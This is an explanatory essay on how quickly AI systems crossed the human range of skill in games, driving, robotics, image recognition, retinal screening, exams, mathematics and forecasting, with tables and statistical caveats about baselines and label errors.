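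The first serious poker program was ORAC, by the poker writer Mike Caro. According to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a history by an independent researcher, ORAC reportedly beat professional-level players in private tests in 1983, but mostly lost to champions at the 1984 World Series of Poker. Nobody formally recorded its results, but it was probably better than a first-time player and worse than a top professional.

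The next notable program, the University of Alberta's Loki, came in 1997. It estimated the chance that its hand was the best and played better than the average person. Its successor PsOpti, in 2002, approximated an equilibrium and confused many opponents with its unusual bets, but the professional Gautam Rao worked out how to beat it. Polaris narrowly lost to two professionals in 2007 and beat a team of six the following year. In 2015 the Alberta group's Cepheus essentially solved the two-player limit game, as even a perfect opponent would win less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand against it. The big blind is the larger of the two bets players must make before seeing their cards.

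No-limit poker took slightly longer. In 2015, Carnegie Mellon University's Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals and lost by about 9 big blinds per 100 hands. Its developers called this a statistical tie, because luck has a large effect on results even over that many hands. Claudico also made some strange bets, once risking $19,000 to win a $700 pot.

In January 2017, Claudico's successor, Libratus, played 120,000 hands of the two-player game against four specialists and won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. Professionals usually regard five as a good margin. Libratus calculated a rough strategy in advance and a finer one for the later stages of each hand during play. Its result against professionals was almost 24 big blinds per 100 hands better than Claudico's had been less than two years earlier.

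In 2019 Carnegie Mellon and Facebook extended this to six players with Pluribus. Playing an equilibrium strategy doesn't guarantee against losing with more than two players, so Pluribus looked a few moves ahead and allowed for opponents changing their strategy. It played 10,000 hands, each against five professionals, and won an average of 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. This is less than twice the standard error, so the evidence that Pluribus was better than its opponents is good but much weaker than for Libratus.

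The crossing time for poker depends on the variant and the milestones chosen. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* gives 18 years for limit poker, but it starts from Loki, which was already above average. Counting from ORAC in 1984, limit poker took 24 years to reach Polaris's win in 2008, or 31 to reach Cepheus. Two-player no-limit poker took 33 years, from ORAC to Libratus. As in draughts, people did little serious work on the game for some of that time.

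### Drone racing

In drone racing, machines have beaten champions using the same physical equipment. Pilots steer small drones through a series of gates while watching live video from an onboard camera. In 2019, the winner of a million-dollar contest for autonomous drones took about twice as long to fly the course as a professional pilot.

By 2022 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich had built Swift, a drone that could race champions. It learned mostly in a simulator and flew using only its onboard camera, sensors and computer. It won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots, and its fastest time beat the best human time by half a second. A racer only as skilled as its opponents would win at least 15 of 25 races about one time in five by chance, so the lap times are better evidence of Swift's skill than the wins. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology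 beat champion pilots in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi.

Autonomous drones went from half a professional's speed to beating champions in less than six years. But these drones raced on courses that their developers could prepare for. The races did not test whether a drone could fly an unfamiliar course after a few practice laps, as a human champion can.

### Driving

In 2004 the US military's research agency held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert, and none covered even eight miles. By late 2025 Waymo, a sister company of Google, was running about 2,500 driverless taxis and giving around 450,000 rides a week in five US cities, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go gave about 11 million driverless rides in 2025.

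Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The table gives some of its figures for crashes with a reported injury, up to September 2025.

| Type of injury crash | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 8 | 198 |
| With pedestrians | 4 | 51 |
| With cyclists | 6 | 36 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 44 | 76 |
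| All types | 94 | 501 |

Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles by then with nobody at the wheel. They had about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, 81% fewer than the 3.9 for human drivers. The data come from Waymo, but small errors in the estimate for human drivers could not explain such a large difference.

The comparison is with average drivers, including drunk, tired and distracted ones, so it does not show that Waymo is safer than the best human drivers. Crash counts could hardly show that for any driver. At 3.9 injury crashes per million miles, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would have one about every 21 years. Many ordinary drivers therefore go decades without one, and their records look the same as those of the best drivers.

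Waymo also does not do everything a human driver does. Stanford HAI notes that driverless services have so far operated mainly in good weather, and that people can intervene remotely when a car needs help. A newly licensed driver can at least attempt an unfamiliar road in the snow. Driverless cars are safer than the average human driver within their service areas, but they have not matched the range of places and conditions in which people can drive.

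### Household and factory work

Robots have made much less progress with housework. Stanford HAI's summary of its main findings gives a success rate of 12% on "real household tasks", but the figure comes from simulated homes in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge. In this contest, programs control a simulated robot through 50 household tasks, which can involve searching several rooms and handling many objects. The winning team, Robot Learning Collective, completed 12.4% of its attempts and scored 26% with partial credit for unfinished tasks.

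The winner nearly always succeeded at some tasks and failed all ten attempts at others. One reason for the failures was that the program learned from demonstrations in which everything went right, so it had no examples of how to recover from a mistake. Another was that it could not always tell from what it saw which stage of the task it had reached. For example, a cupboard may look the same before and after the robot has put something inside.

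The contest has no formal human baseline, but people produced the demonstrations by remotely controlling the same simulated robot. The robot's body can therefore do the tasks, and the programs lack the skill to control it. Even a beginner at housework would likely finish far more than one task in eight, so AI has probably not reached the bottom of the human range.

Shorter tasks are much easier. On RLBench, a set of 18 simulated tasks such as picking up and stacking objects, the best success rate rose from about 48% in 2022 to 89.4% by January 2026. These tasks take place in a controlled setting and need only a few steps. A program that gets each step right 90% of the time and cannot recover from errors would complete a 20-step task only 12% of the time. This may partly explain why scores on the two tests are so far apart.

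Robots have begun to do some useful work in factories, which are more predictable than homes. Figure AI's humanoid robot, Figure 02, spent 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina and loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours. That is roughly one part every 50 seconds, but we can't tell where this falls in the human range without data on people doing the same job.

The next scores for household tasks will be hard to compare with the 2025 scores. Stanford's *2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge* (2026) doubled the number of tasks to 100, added new homes and supplied 20,000 human demonstrations. It ranks teams by a score that includes partial credit.

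## Why was the crossing short in image recognition, and do human ceilings explain it?

Programs crossed the human range in labelling photographs in three years, while robots have barely begun to cross it in housework. One possible explanation is that the human ceiling for labelling photographs is low. Few people practise the task, the official answers come from other people, who make mistakes, and accuracy cannot rise above 100%. All three could make the human range narrower than in chess, so a program improving at the same rate would cross it sooner.

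### The ImageNet contest

ImageNet contains over 14 million images, which online workers sorted into more than 20,000 categories. From 2010 its creators ran a yearly contest using 1,000 of the categories. Entrants trained their programs on the same set of about 1.2 million labelled photographs, and the organisers scored them on photographs whose labels they had kept secret. The main measure was top-five accuracy, the share of photographs for which the official label is among the five categories a person or program names.

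The five people who set AI Impacts' beginner level scored between 74% and 89%, with a median of 81%. They had no time limit, so their scores partly reflect their patience. The best program of 2010 scored 71.8%, below all five. In 2012 a program called AlexNet scored 84.7%, an error rate of 15.3%. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives its error rate as 16.4%. Both figures are lower than the median beginner's 19%.

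AlexNet was a deep neural network, a program that passes an image's pixels through many layers of weighted sums to produce a score for each category. In training, it compared its scores for each image with the official label and shifted its weights slightly so that the right category would score higher next time. It repeated this many times for the whole collection. Earlier winners had relied on visual features that researchers designed by hand.

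| Who labelled the photographs | Top-five error |
|---|---|
| Best program of 2010 | 28.2% |
| Median of five untrained people | 19% |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 15.3% |
| Annotator who practised on 100 photographs | 12.0% |
| GoogLeNet, 2014 | 6.7% |
| Annotator who practised on 500 photographs | 5.1% |
| ResNet, 2015 | 4.49% |
| SENet, 2017 | 2.25% |

The start of the crossing depends heavily on which beginner the programs are compared with. Programs passed the weakest of the five beginners in 2011 or 2012 and the strongest in 2013 or 2014. The crossing therefore took about one to four years.

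The end date is firmer. The annotator's 5.1% error rate was measured on 1,500 photographs, so its margin of error is about 1.1 percentage points either way. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported the first lower error rate, 4.94%, in February 2015, and a single copy of ResNet reached 4.49% later that year. Both results are within that margin, but the version of ResNet that won the 2015 contest clearly beat the annotator, with an error rate of 3.57%. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* warned that beating people on this collection does not mean that machines are better at recognising objects in general.

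### How little people practise

The human record in this contest comes from two people. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the two practised and then labelled photographs from the secret test set, with 13 example images of each category for reference. Karpathy, the computer scientist who built the labelling website, wrote that the best annotators reached 5.1% error "after a lot of training". But the better annotator practised on only 500 photographs, which would take about eight hours at the average pace of one a minute. A chess champion has usually trained for well over a decade.

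The annotators' mistakes suggest that more practice would have helped. Nearly half of the weaker annotator's errors came from failing to notice that the right category was on the list. The better annotator made about a quarter of their errors for the same reason, and over a third by confusing similar animals, such as some of the contest's 120 or so breeds of dog. The two also tended to fail on different photographs, and at least one of them was right on 97.6% of the 204 that both labelled. That figure is inflated because the pair had ten guesses instead of five, but it suggests that 94.9% was well short of what a person could achieve.

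Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* by training people much harder. Five of the researchers practised for about two months on 3,000 photographs. They drilled themselves on dogs, monkeys and insects, wrote a guide to telling categories apart, and could look at 100 examples of each category while they worked. Each then labelled 2,000 other photographs, which took a median of 36 working hours. Three of the five had seen these photographs more than six months earlier, but the best score came from one of the two who had not.

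Shankar and colleagues also replaced the top-five measure. Under that measure, someone who sees a turtle can guarantee a point by listing all five of the contest's turtle categories, without knowing which turtle it is. They instead allowed one guess per photograph and accepted any category that applied to it.

On this measure, the five people scored between 91.9% and 97.3%, and the best program scored 95.5%. The paper describes the best program and the best person as comparable, but its statistical test favoured the person. The programs of early 2015, which had supposedly just become superhuman, were 3 to 9 percentage points behind the five people. If the standard is a person who has practised for two months instead of a day, the crossing took at least eight years, from 2012 to 2020.

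People also did better than programs on unfamiliar photographs. The researchers tested both on a second set, collected earlier by closely following the original procedure. Every person scored within one point of their result on the first set, while the best program fell from 95.5% to 89.6%. On photographs of objects instead of animals, the best person scored over 99% on both sets, and the best program scored 95% on the first and 89% on the second. The programs' lead in 2015 therefore depended partly on the contest's many animal categories and on the similarity between its training and test photographs.

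### Diabetic retinopathy

Doctors who diagnose diabetic retinopathy have trained for years, so lack of practice cannot explain a low ceiling on their accuracy. The grader, a doctor or a program, checks each image of the eye for signs such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. Researchers measure accuracy by sensitivity, the share of diseased cases the grader catches, and specificity, the share of healthy cases it clears. A program gives each image a score and flags those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold increases sensitivity but reduces specificity.

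Johnson uses the average of 14 ophthalmologists as expert level. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence and Deep Learning in Eye Diseases* gives results for several programs from the years between the first program and Google's.

| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 ophthalmologists | 82% | 95% |
| First program, 1996 | 88.4% | 83.5% |
| 2008 program | 84% | 64% |
| 2013 program | 96.8% | 59.4% |
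| 2015 program | 93.3% | 72.2% |
| Google's program, 2016 | 97.5% | 93.4% |

The 1996 program was a small neural network. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports that its developers tested it on 200 images from people with diabetes and 101 normal images, treating one ophthalmologist's judgement as the correct answer. The program was close to expert level, but no program matched the experts for another twenty years.

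The tests used different patients and different definitions of a positive case, so the results do not form a single curve, and the programs' apparent decline after 1996 is unlikely to be real. The 2016 result is clearer because Google's program and eight ophthalmologists graded the same images. The program did about as well as the ophthalmologists.

Commercial systems still vary widely in accuracy. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) compared eight of them on 201,438 visits to a London screening programme. The systems detected between 83.7% and 98.7% of cases serious enough for referral, and raised false alarms for between 4.3% and 61.4% of patients with no visible disease.

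Some of this variation reflects the choice of threshold for flagging a case, since the most sensitive system also raised the most false alarms. But the second most sensitive system caught 98.2% of cases with false alarms for only 26.4% of these patients, so the systems also differ in skill.

The screening programme expects its human graders to have a sensitivity above 85% and a specificity above 80%. Only one of the eight systems, made by Remidio, met both standards. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because the systems flag any sign of the disease, including mild cases that need no referral. The systems did much better on the disease's most advanced stage, catching 95.8% to 99.5% of cases. Human graders doing the first check caught 96.4% of cases where this stage was active.

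In an earlier, less favourable comparison, researchers in 2021 tested seven systems on images from 23,724 American veterans, according to a 2026 review in Retinal Physician. Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%, and most of the systems were no better than human graders. In a Thai trial described in the same review, a program matched specialists but rejected between 8% and 39% of images as too low in quality. The best program reached expert level in 2016, but a clinic that bought a system several years later could not assume that it would perform as well.

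### Mistakes in the labels

Image recognition programs are scored against labels chosen by people, so a program loses a point when it gives the right answer and the label is wrong. Chess does not have this problem because the result of a game does not depend on anyone's opinion.

*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) measured how much the choice of reference standard matters in grading diabetic retinopathy. Three retina specialists graded each image separately, then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. Judged against that consensus, each specialist alone had caught only 74% to 82% of moderate or worse cases, and a majority vote of the three caught 88%. If the researchers had treated the majority vote as correct, they would have penalized a program for catching the other 12%.

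Poor labels can also hide progress. Krause and colleagues measured the probability that a program scores a random diseased image higher than a random healthy one. With sharper images, this probability rose from 0.952 to 0.984 when the consensus was the standard, but by less than 1% when the majority vote was. The program had improved by the same amount in both cases, but the cruder labels barely showed it. They note that doctors also disagree about images in radiology and pathology, so the same problem probably affects those fields.

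Rudnicka and colleagues' standard has a similar weakness. In London, a second grader checks every case in which the first grader finds disease, but only 10% of those the first grader clears. If the first grader misses disease, the mistake usually becomes the official answer. A system that detects the disease is then marked as giving a false alarm, while the grader who missed it is marked as correct.

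ImageNet has many mistakes of this kind. Russakovsky and colleagues found only 5 wrong labels in 1,500 photographs, or 0.3%. But Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled 50,000 photographs for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) and judged about 12% of the original labels wrong. Nearly 4% of the photographs showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories, and a third showed things from several. The new team was also stricter than Russakovsky's. It changed one label from Saharan horned viper to sidewinder, a nearly identical snake, after tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

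If we leave out the photographs that fit no category, 8.6% of the original labels were wrong. A program that always gave a correct answer could therefore match the original labels at most 91.4% of the time. The best program in the comparison, EVA-02, matched them 91.3% of the time, but it was right on about 97% of the correctly labelled photographs and only about a third of the mislabelled ones. The totals imply that it repeated the original label's mistake on at least another third of the mislabelled photographs. It had probably learned the labellers' mistakes from its training photographs, which the same process had labelled.

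Programs trained less closely on these labels gained more from the corrections. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, tested general-purpose models that handle both text and images on 625 of the categories. Correcting the labels raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 76.4% to 82.4% and another model's by 10.8 points, while EVA-02's fell by 0.1. The researchers then showed their annotators some of the photographs that GPT-4o had labelled differently from them. In about half of these cases, the annotators accepted the model's answer or added it to their own. On difficult photographs, a trained person's label was hardly more reliable than the model's.

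These labeling mistakes matter most near the top of the scale. *When does dough become a bagel?* examined programs that scored above 97% on a version of ImageNet that accepts several labels per photograph. Nearly half of the answers marked wrong were correct, but 40% were obviously wrong. In 2015, by contrast, wrong labels and photographs with several objects accounted for less than a quarter of the better annotator's errors. Without those errors, the annotator's error rate would still have been about 4%, so bad labels did little to lower the human standard that programs passed that year.

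### The width of the range in Elo-type points

Accuracy stops at 100% while an Elo rating has no limit, but we can compare the two by turning accuracy into odds. Rearranged, the Elo formula gives a player who expects to score *E* per game a lead of

$$d = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{E}{1-E}$$

over the opponent. Suppose that each photograph is an opponent, and that a person beats it by labelling it correctly. The gap between the trained annotator and the median beginner is then

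$$400\,\log_{10}\frac{0.949/0.051}{0.81/0.19} = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{18.6}{4.26} \approx 256 \text{ points.}$$

In chess, the range from a beginner at about 800 to Kasparov's record of 2851 is about 2,050 points, or eight times as wide.

This comparison assumes that all the photographs are equally hard, and that multiplying the odds of labelling a photograph correctly by ten takes as much skill as multiplying the odds of beating a chess opponent by ten. The first assumption is false, which makes the gap look too small. If half the photographs were so easy that nobody missed them, the same two scores would give a gap of 293 points. There is no obvious way to test the second assumption, so the result is only a rough guide.

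The table shows how far each ceiling could have narrowed the range. It uses 0.3% as the label limit because Russakovsky and colleagues estimated that figure for the contest's own test set.

| Top of the range, starting from the median beginner | Top-five accuracy | Width in points | Share of the chess range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better trained annotator | 94.9% | 256 | An eighth |
| At least one of two annotators correct | 97.6% | 392 | About a fifth |
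| Perfect labeller, with 0.3% of labels wrong | 99.7% | 757 | Over a third |

More practice could have made the human range at least 50% wider. But even a perfect labeller would have been only 757 points above the beginner, because the wrong labels would have made some correct answers count as mistakes. To match the width of the chess range, a person would have to make only one mistake in about 570,000 photographs. The contest's full test set had 100,000, too few to measure such a person's accuracy even if every label were correct.

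The range is also narrow because beginners start high. Someone who picked five categories at random would be right 0.5% of the time, which puts the median beginner 1,171 points above random guessing. Training added only another 256 points. Programs had to gain most of those points before they reached the human range, which helps explain why they spent over 14 years below it.

### What a narrow range leaves unexplained

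The chess range is eight times as wide as the ImageNet range but took sixteen times as long to cross, so width leaves a factor of two unexplained, even if the units are comparable. Chess programs gained about 42 points a year over 49 years. At that speed, the 256 points in ImageNet would have taken about six years to cross, but programs needed only three.

The progress lasted several years. Between 2010 and 2017, the contest's winning programs gained about 490 points, or 70 a year. That is closer to the average of 84 points a year in Go than to the rate in chess.

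Using better-trained people as the human standard would change the calculation but would not clearly remove the difference. If the standard is the pair of annotators' 97.6%, the crossing ended in 2017, and programs gained 78 points a year. Shankar and colleagues' standard gives a slower rate, but nobody has tested beginners on their measure. Programs typically score about 7 percentage points lower on it than on top-five accuracy. If people do too, the median beginner would score about 74%, and the range from there to the best person's 97.3% would be about 440 points. Programs took at least eight years to cross that range, so they gained at most 55 points a year, or 1.3 times the rate in chess.

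This explanation fits diabetic retinopathy less well. The average of sensitivity and specificity was about 86% for the 1996 program and 88.5% for the ophthalmologists, a gap of only 40 Elo points. Programs took twenty years to close it, but at the rate they improved in chess they would have needed one. The 1996 test was small and the doctors' figures come from other patients, so the real gap may have been several times larger, but even 200 points would have taken only five years at that rate.

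The two crossings ended in 2015 and 2016, after researchers began to train deep neural networks on very large collections of labelled images. Google's program learned from 128,175 images of eyes, and the ImageNet programs from over a million photographs. The crossing in labelling photographs was short partly because the best programs were still around beginner level when the new method arrived, and it soon carried them past trained people too. The crossing in diagnosing retinopathy was long because earlier methods had brought programs to just below expert level, where they stalled for years.

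## How long has it taken language models in examinations, mathematics and forecasting?

A language model learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Unlike a chess program or an image classifier, which does one job, it can attempt almost any task that people can put into words. Researchers can therefore watch the same few models overtake people on many different tests. When models have done so since 2023, it has usually taken them between one and two years, though they rarely started at beginner level.

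| Test | Human baseline | Earlier AI result | Later AI result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate science questions (GPQA) | 65%, experts in the subject | 39%, late 2023 | 87.7%, December 2024 |
| Accounting tasks | 37%, average of 12 junior accountants | Near 0%, a 2024 model | 100%, 2026 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold-medal standard | 28 of 42 points, 2024 | 35 of 42 points, 2025 |
| Forecasting contests on Metaculus | A team of ten professionals | 20 points behind, mid-2025 | 0.26 points behind, summer 2026 |
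| ARC-AGI-3 puzzles | People can solve all of them | Under 1%, March 2026 | 70% to 100%, November 2026, depending on the setup |

### Science, accounting and medicine

Experts scored 65% on GPQA, which probably understates what they knew. Margondai and colleagues give 74% after excluding errors that the experts themselves identified. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* lists two other expert scores, 69.7% and 81.2%, on a subset of the questions called Diamond. The choice of baseline hardly changes the date when models overtook experts, because OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7% in December 2024, above all of them.

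Lucky guesses inflate low scores on a test with four options. If people and models guess at random on every question they can't answer, the best model of late 2023 could answer 19% of the questions without guessing, the experts could answer 53%, and o3 could answer 84%.

On the Elo-type scale used to compare ImageNet with chess, going from 39% to 87.7% is a gain of about 420 points. Chess programs took ten years to gain that much, and the winning ImageNet programs took six. The units are only roughly comparable, but the difference is large enough to suggest that models improved unusually fast on these questions, as well as having a short distance to cover. Epoch AI audited the Diamond questions and found that the large majority were valid, so bad questions are unlikely to explain the result. It could not rule out that models had seen some of the questions in training.

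A small study of accountants covers more of the human range. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes how Mercor, a company that builds tests for AI, hired 12 junior accountants to do simplified versions of its accounting tasks. Their accuracy ranged from 0% to about 90% and averaged 37%. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored near 0%. OpenAI's o3 passed the average accountant in spring 2025, and GPT-5 later reached about 69%. By October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes, while most of the accountants' attempts took between half an hour and three hours.

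Models therefore went from the bottom of this group to above its best member in less than two and a half years. However, the best of 12 junior accountants is much less skilled than the best accountant in the world, and the tasks were of medium length and clearly defined.

The evidence from medicine is weaker. A Microsoft system correctly diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of 304 published hospital cases, compared with an average of 20% for 21 physicians. Margondai and colleagues discount this result because the cases were extreme and the physicians were generalists who could not use search engines or consult colleagues. Doctors with their usual resources would probably have scored higher, so the result does not show that AI has surpassed them.

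### Mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school pupils, with six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, scored 28 points, a silver-medal score. Experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language that a computer can check, and the systems then ran for days, whereas contestants have nine hours. A year later, the company's Gemini Deep Think worked from the problems in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit and scored 35 points, officially certified as gold-medal standard. The problems are new each year, so memorised answers cannot explain the improvement.

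About one contestant in twelve wins a gold medal, and the best often get full marks. Gemini's 35 points therefore put it among the world's best young mathematicians, but not above all of them.

Research problems are harder, partly because nobody knows in advance which methods will work. In June 2026, the best model solved six or seven of ten research-level problems in the second round of a test called First Proof (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*). Later that year, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult problems with answers that a program can check.

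The closest human figure for FrontierMath is 35%, the share of problems solved by at least one team at a 2025 event. About 40 exceptional undergraduates and specialists worked in teams for four and a half hours with internet access. Their score is not directly comparable with the 98% on the hardest problems, because Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced a second version of the collection in June, after the human event, and the teams might have solved many more problems in a week. Even so, 98% is far above what they managed.

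By November 2026, AI was also proving results that no mathematician had managed to prove. Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, reports that a research system from PSI, running on an unreleased Anthropic model, proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing by its third day. An OpenAI system produced a proof on Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind much of particle physics, and the written proof is 1,147 pages long (Linford, 2026, *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*).

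OpenAI also produced a version of the Yang–Mills proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Physicists appointed by the company have affirmed this version. A computer can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but people still have to judge whether the formal statement matches the original problem.

On these problems, AI did better than every mathematician who had tried them. We still can't tell whether it is better than the best mathematicians at mathematics as a whole, because announcements of solved problems leave out the ones that models failed to solve. Mathematicians also have no equivalent of an Elo rating, so we can't date precisely when AI surpasses them. But AI took only a little over two years to go from a silver medal in a school contest to proofs that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to find.

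### Forecasting

Forecasting questions have an advantage over examinations because nobody knows the answers when the contest takes place. Since 2024, the forecasting website Metaculus has run contests between AI bots and professional forecasters it selects for their past accuracy. The questions cover subjects such as elections, petrol prices and company deliveries, and most ask for the probability that something will happen.

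On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals is

$$S = 100 \ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{pros}}}$$

where each *p* is the probability that a team gave to the outcome that actually occurred. If an event happens after the professionals gave it 80% and the bots gave it 70%, the bots score about −13. A score of zero means that the two teams did equally well.

| Contest | Bots' average score | Bots' probability for the actual outcome, as a share of the professionals' | Were the professionals significantly ahead? |
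|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 89% | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 91% | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 84% | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 82% | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 99% | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% | No |

The third column converts each average score back into a ratio of probabilities. The gap seems to have widened before it closed, but the widening may be chance, because Metaculus's 95% confidence intervals for the first contest (−21.8 to −0.7) and the mid-2025 contest (−28.6 to −11.4) overlap considerably. The improvement by spring 2026 is much too large to dismiss as chance, since that contest's interval is −4.9 to 2.4.

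Metaculus picks the ten best bots using questions that the professionals do not answer, so a bot cannot get onto the team through luck on the questions both teams answer. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. In spring 2026 the professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it together, while the bots had an hour and a half.

The best human forecasters still have a slight lead over the best bots. In spring 2026, nine of the ten professionals ranked above every bot. By summer only four did, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The results show that a team of good bots can match a team of professionals. Individual rankings depend more on luck than team scores do, so it is still unclear whether any bot is better than the best human forecaster.

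Better models account for only part of the improvement. Metaculus also enters its own bots, which give different models the same simple instructions. The best of these came second out of 96 in mid-2025 but only 18th out of 173 in spring 2026, because other entrants had built better software for searching the news and combining forecasts. Hobbyists made seven of the ten best bots.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably matched superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with a company that makes forecasting bots, thinks language models are now close to the best human forecasters on social and political questions, after arguing a year earlier that they could not compete. In September,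 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. AFP reported that no AI had won it before.

Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, disputes the claim of parity in *Not So Fast*. It argues that an AI that relies on market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, even if the market is overreacting to news. It gives an example in which superforecasters barely changed their forecast and turned out to be right. It also reports that language models have not matched its forecasters in work for clients, but acknowledges that the sample is small.

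The professionals' large lead on Metaculus, which Good Judgment also cites, had almost disappeared by spring 2026. Good Judgment's objection that Metaculus asks only short-term questions is stronger. The spring questions all resolved within about five months, so the contests provide little evidence of how well AI can forecast events several years away.

### Puzzles that are easy for people

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a player can explore an unfamiliar environment and work out what to do. It also compares the number of actions the player needs with a human baseline. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and the leading models scored under 1%. By October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%. Greg Kamradt of the foundation said the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

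This result depends on the setup. GPT-6 Astra played through an adapter that lets a model keep its earlier reasoning from one step to the next. MindStudio, a software company, cautions against comparing the model's score with those of older models tested under less favourable conditions. In November, ARC Prize verified that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapted setup, but it scored 70.3% on the standard one. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

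The adapted setup is arguably a fairer comparison with people, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago, but the standard setup is better for comparing models with one another. AI went from almost complete failure to roughly the human baseline in at most seven months on the adapted setup, and has covered most of that distance in eight months on the standard one.

Progress on the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, was slower. The best models scored under 5% when it came out in 2025. Margondai and colleagues note that at the end of that year the best models were still far below people, who succeeded in 62% of 13,405 recorded attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, about a year and a half after the test's release.

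These times are short partly because researchers build such tests from puzzles that people find easy and current models cannot do. Models therefore score near zero at first, while ordinary people score near the top. The human range is so narrow that AI can cross it almost as soon as it reaches the bottom of that range. The time is also measured only from the test's release, although the skills needed to solve the puzzles may have been developing for years.

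### People and models on one scale

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's study, which put groups of people and AI models on one scale, also estimates when AI passed each group. The scale rests on Epoch AI's statistical model, in which the expected score of a person or AI on a test is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

Here *C* is the capability of the person or AI, *D* is the difficulty of the test, and *a* sets how steeply scores rise with capability. An AI whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores, which makes it possible to compare two models that have never taken the same test.

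The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab used scores from published studies to add groups of people to the data as if they were models. It then fitted a straight line to the capabilities of the top three AI models over time and found when the line reached each group's level.

| Group | Examples of the people tested | Capability | When AI reached this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | Online workers | 0.55 | December 2022 |
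| Skilled generalist | People with doctoral training in another subject | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | People with doctoral training in the subject | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Top performer | A three-time Olympiad gold medallist | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

If the forecast is right, AI will have taken just under five years to go from the average human to the top performer. This is much longer than the year or two that individual tests suggest, because the scale covers far more of the human range. It is still about a tenth of the time AI took to cross the range in chess, though the starting points may differ, since an average person taking a science test is not necessarily a beginner.

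The dates are more uncertain than they look. The level of the top performers comes from only two scores: 90% by the gold medallist on the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics competitions, and 90% by the best player on GeoBench, a test of working out where a photograph was taken. The experts' level comes from two results on GPQA and a score of 89.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. MMLU's creators estimated that score rather than measuring it. The study's range for the last crossing, May 2027 to March 2028, leaves out the uncertainty about how good top performers are. With only two scores, that uncertainty could easily matter more than the uncertainty about AI progress.

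The researchers left out eight of the 38 tests, including the first version of ARC-AGI, because they are easy for people but hard for AI. The model assumes that tests that are harder for AI are also harder for people, which isn't true of these eight. Leaving them out removes much of the evidence of what ordinary people do better than AI, so the dates apply only to technical and scientific questions.

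The line rises by about 0.8 a year, so it predicts that the best models will be at about 3.8 by December 2026, well above the experts and ten months away from the level of the top performers. In mathematics, models seem to be ahead of this prediction, since AI has already proved theorems that the best mathematicians could not. In forecasting, they have matched professionals but not clearly passed the best individuals, which is close to what the line predicts.

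In other tasks, language models are further behind top humans. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to finish the card-based strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of games at its basic difficulty. But at the hardest difficulty, the best model won 20% of its games, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players. On the game's sequel, released in 2026, models won 35% of games, compared with about 95% for top players.

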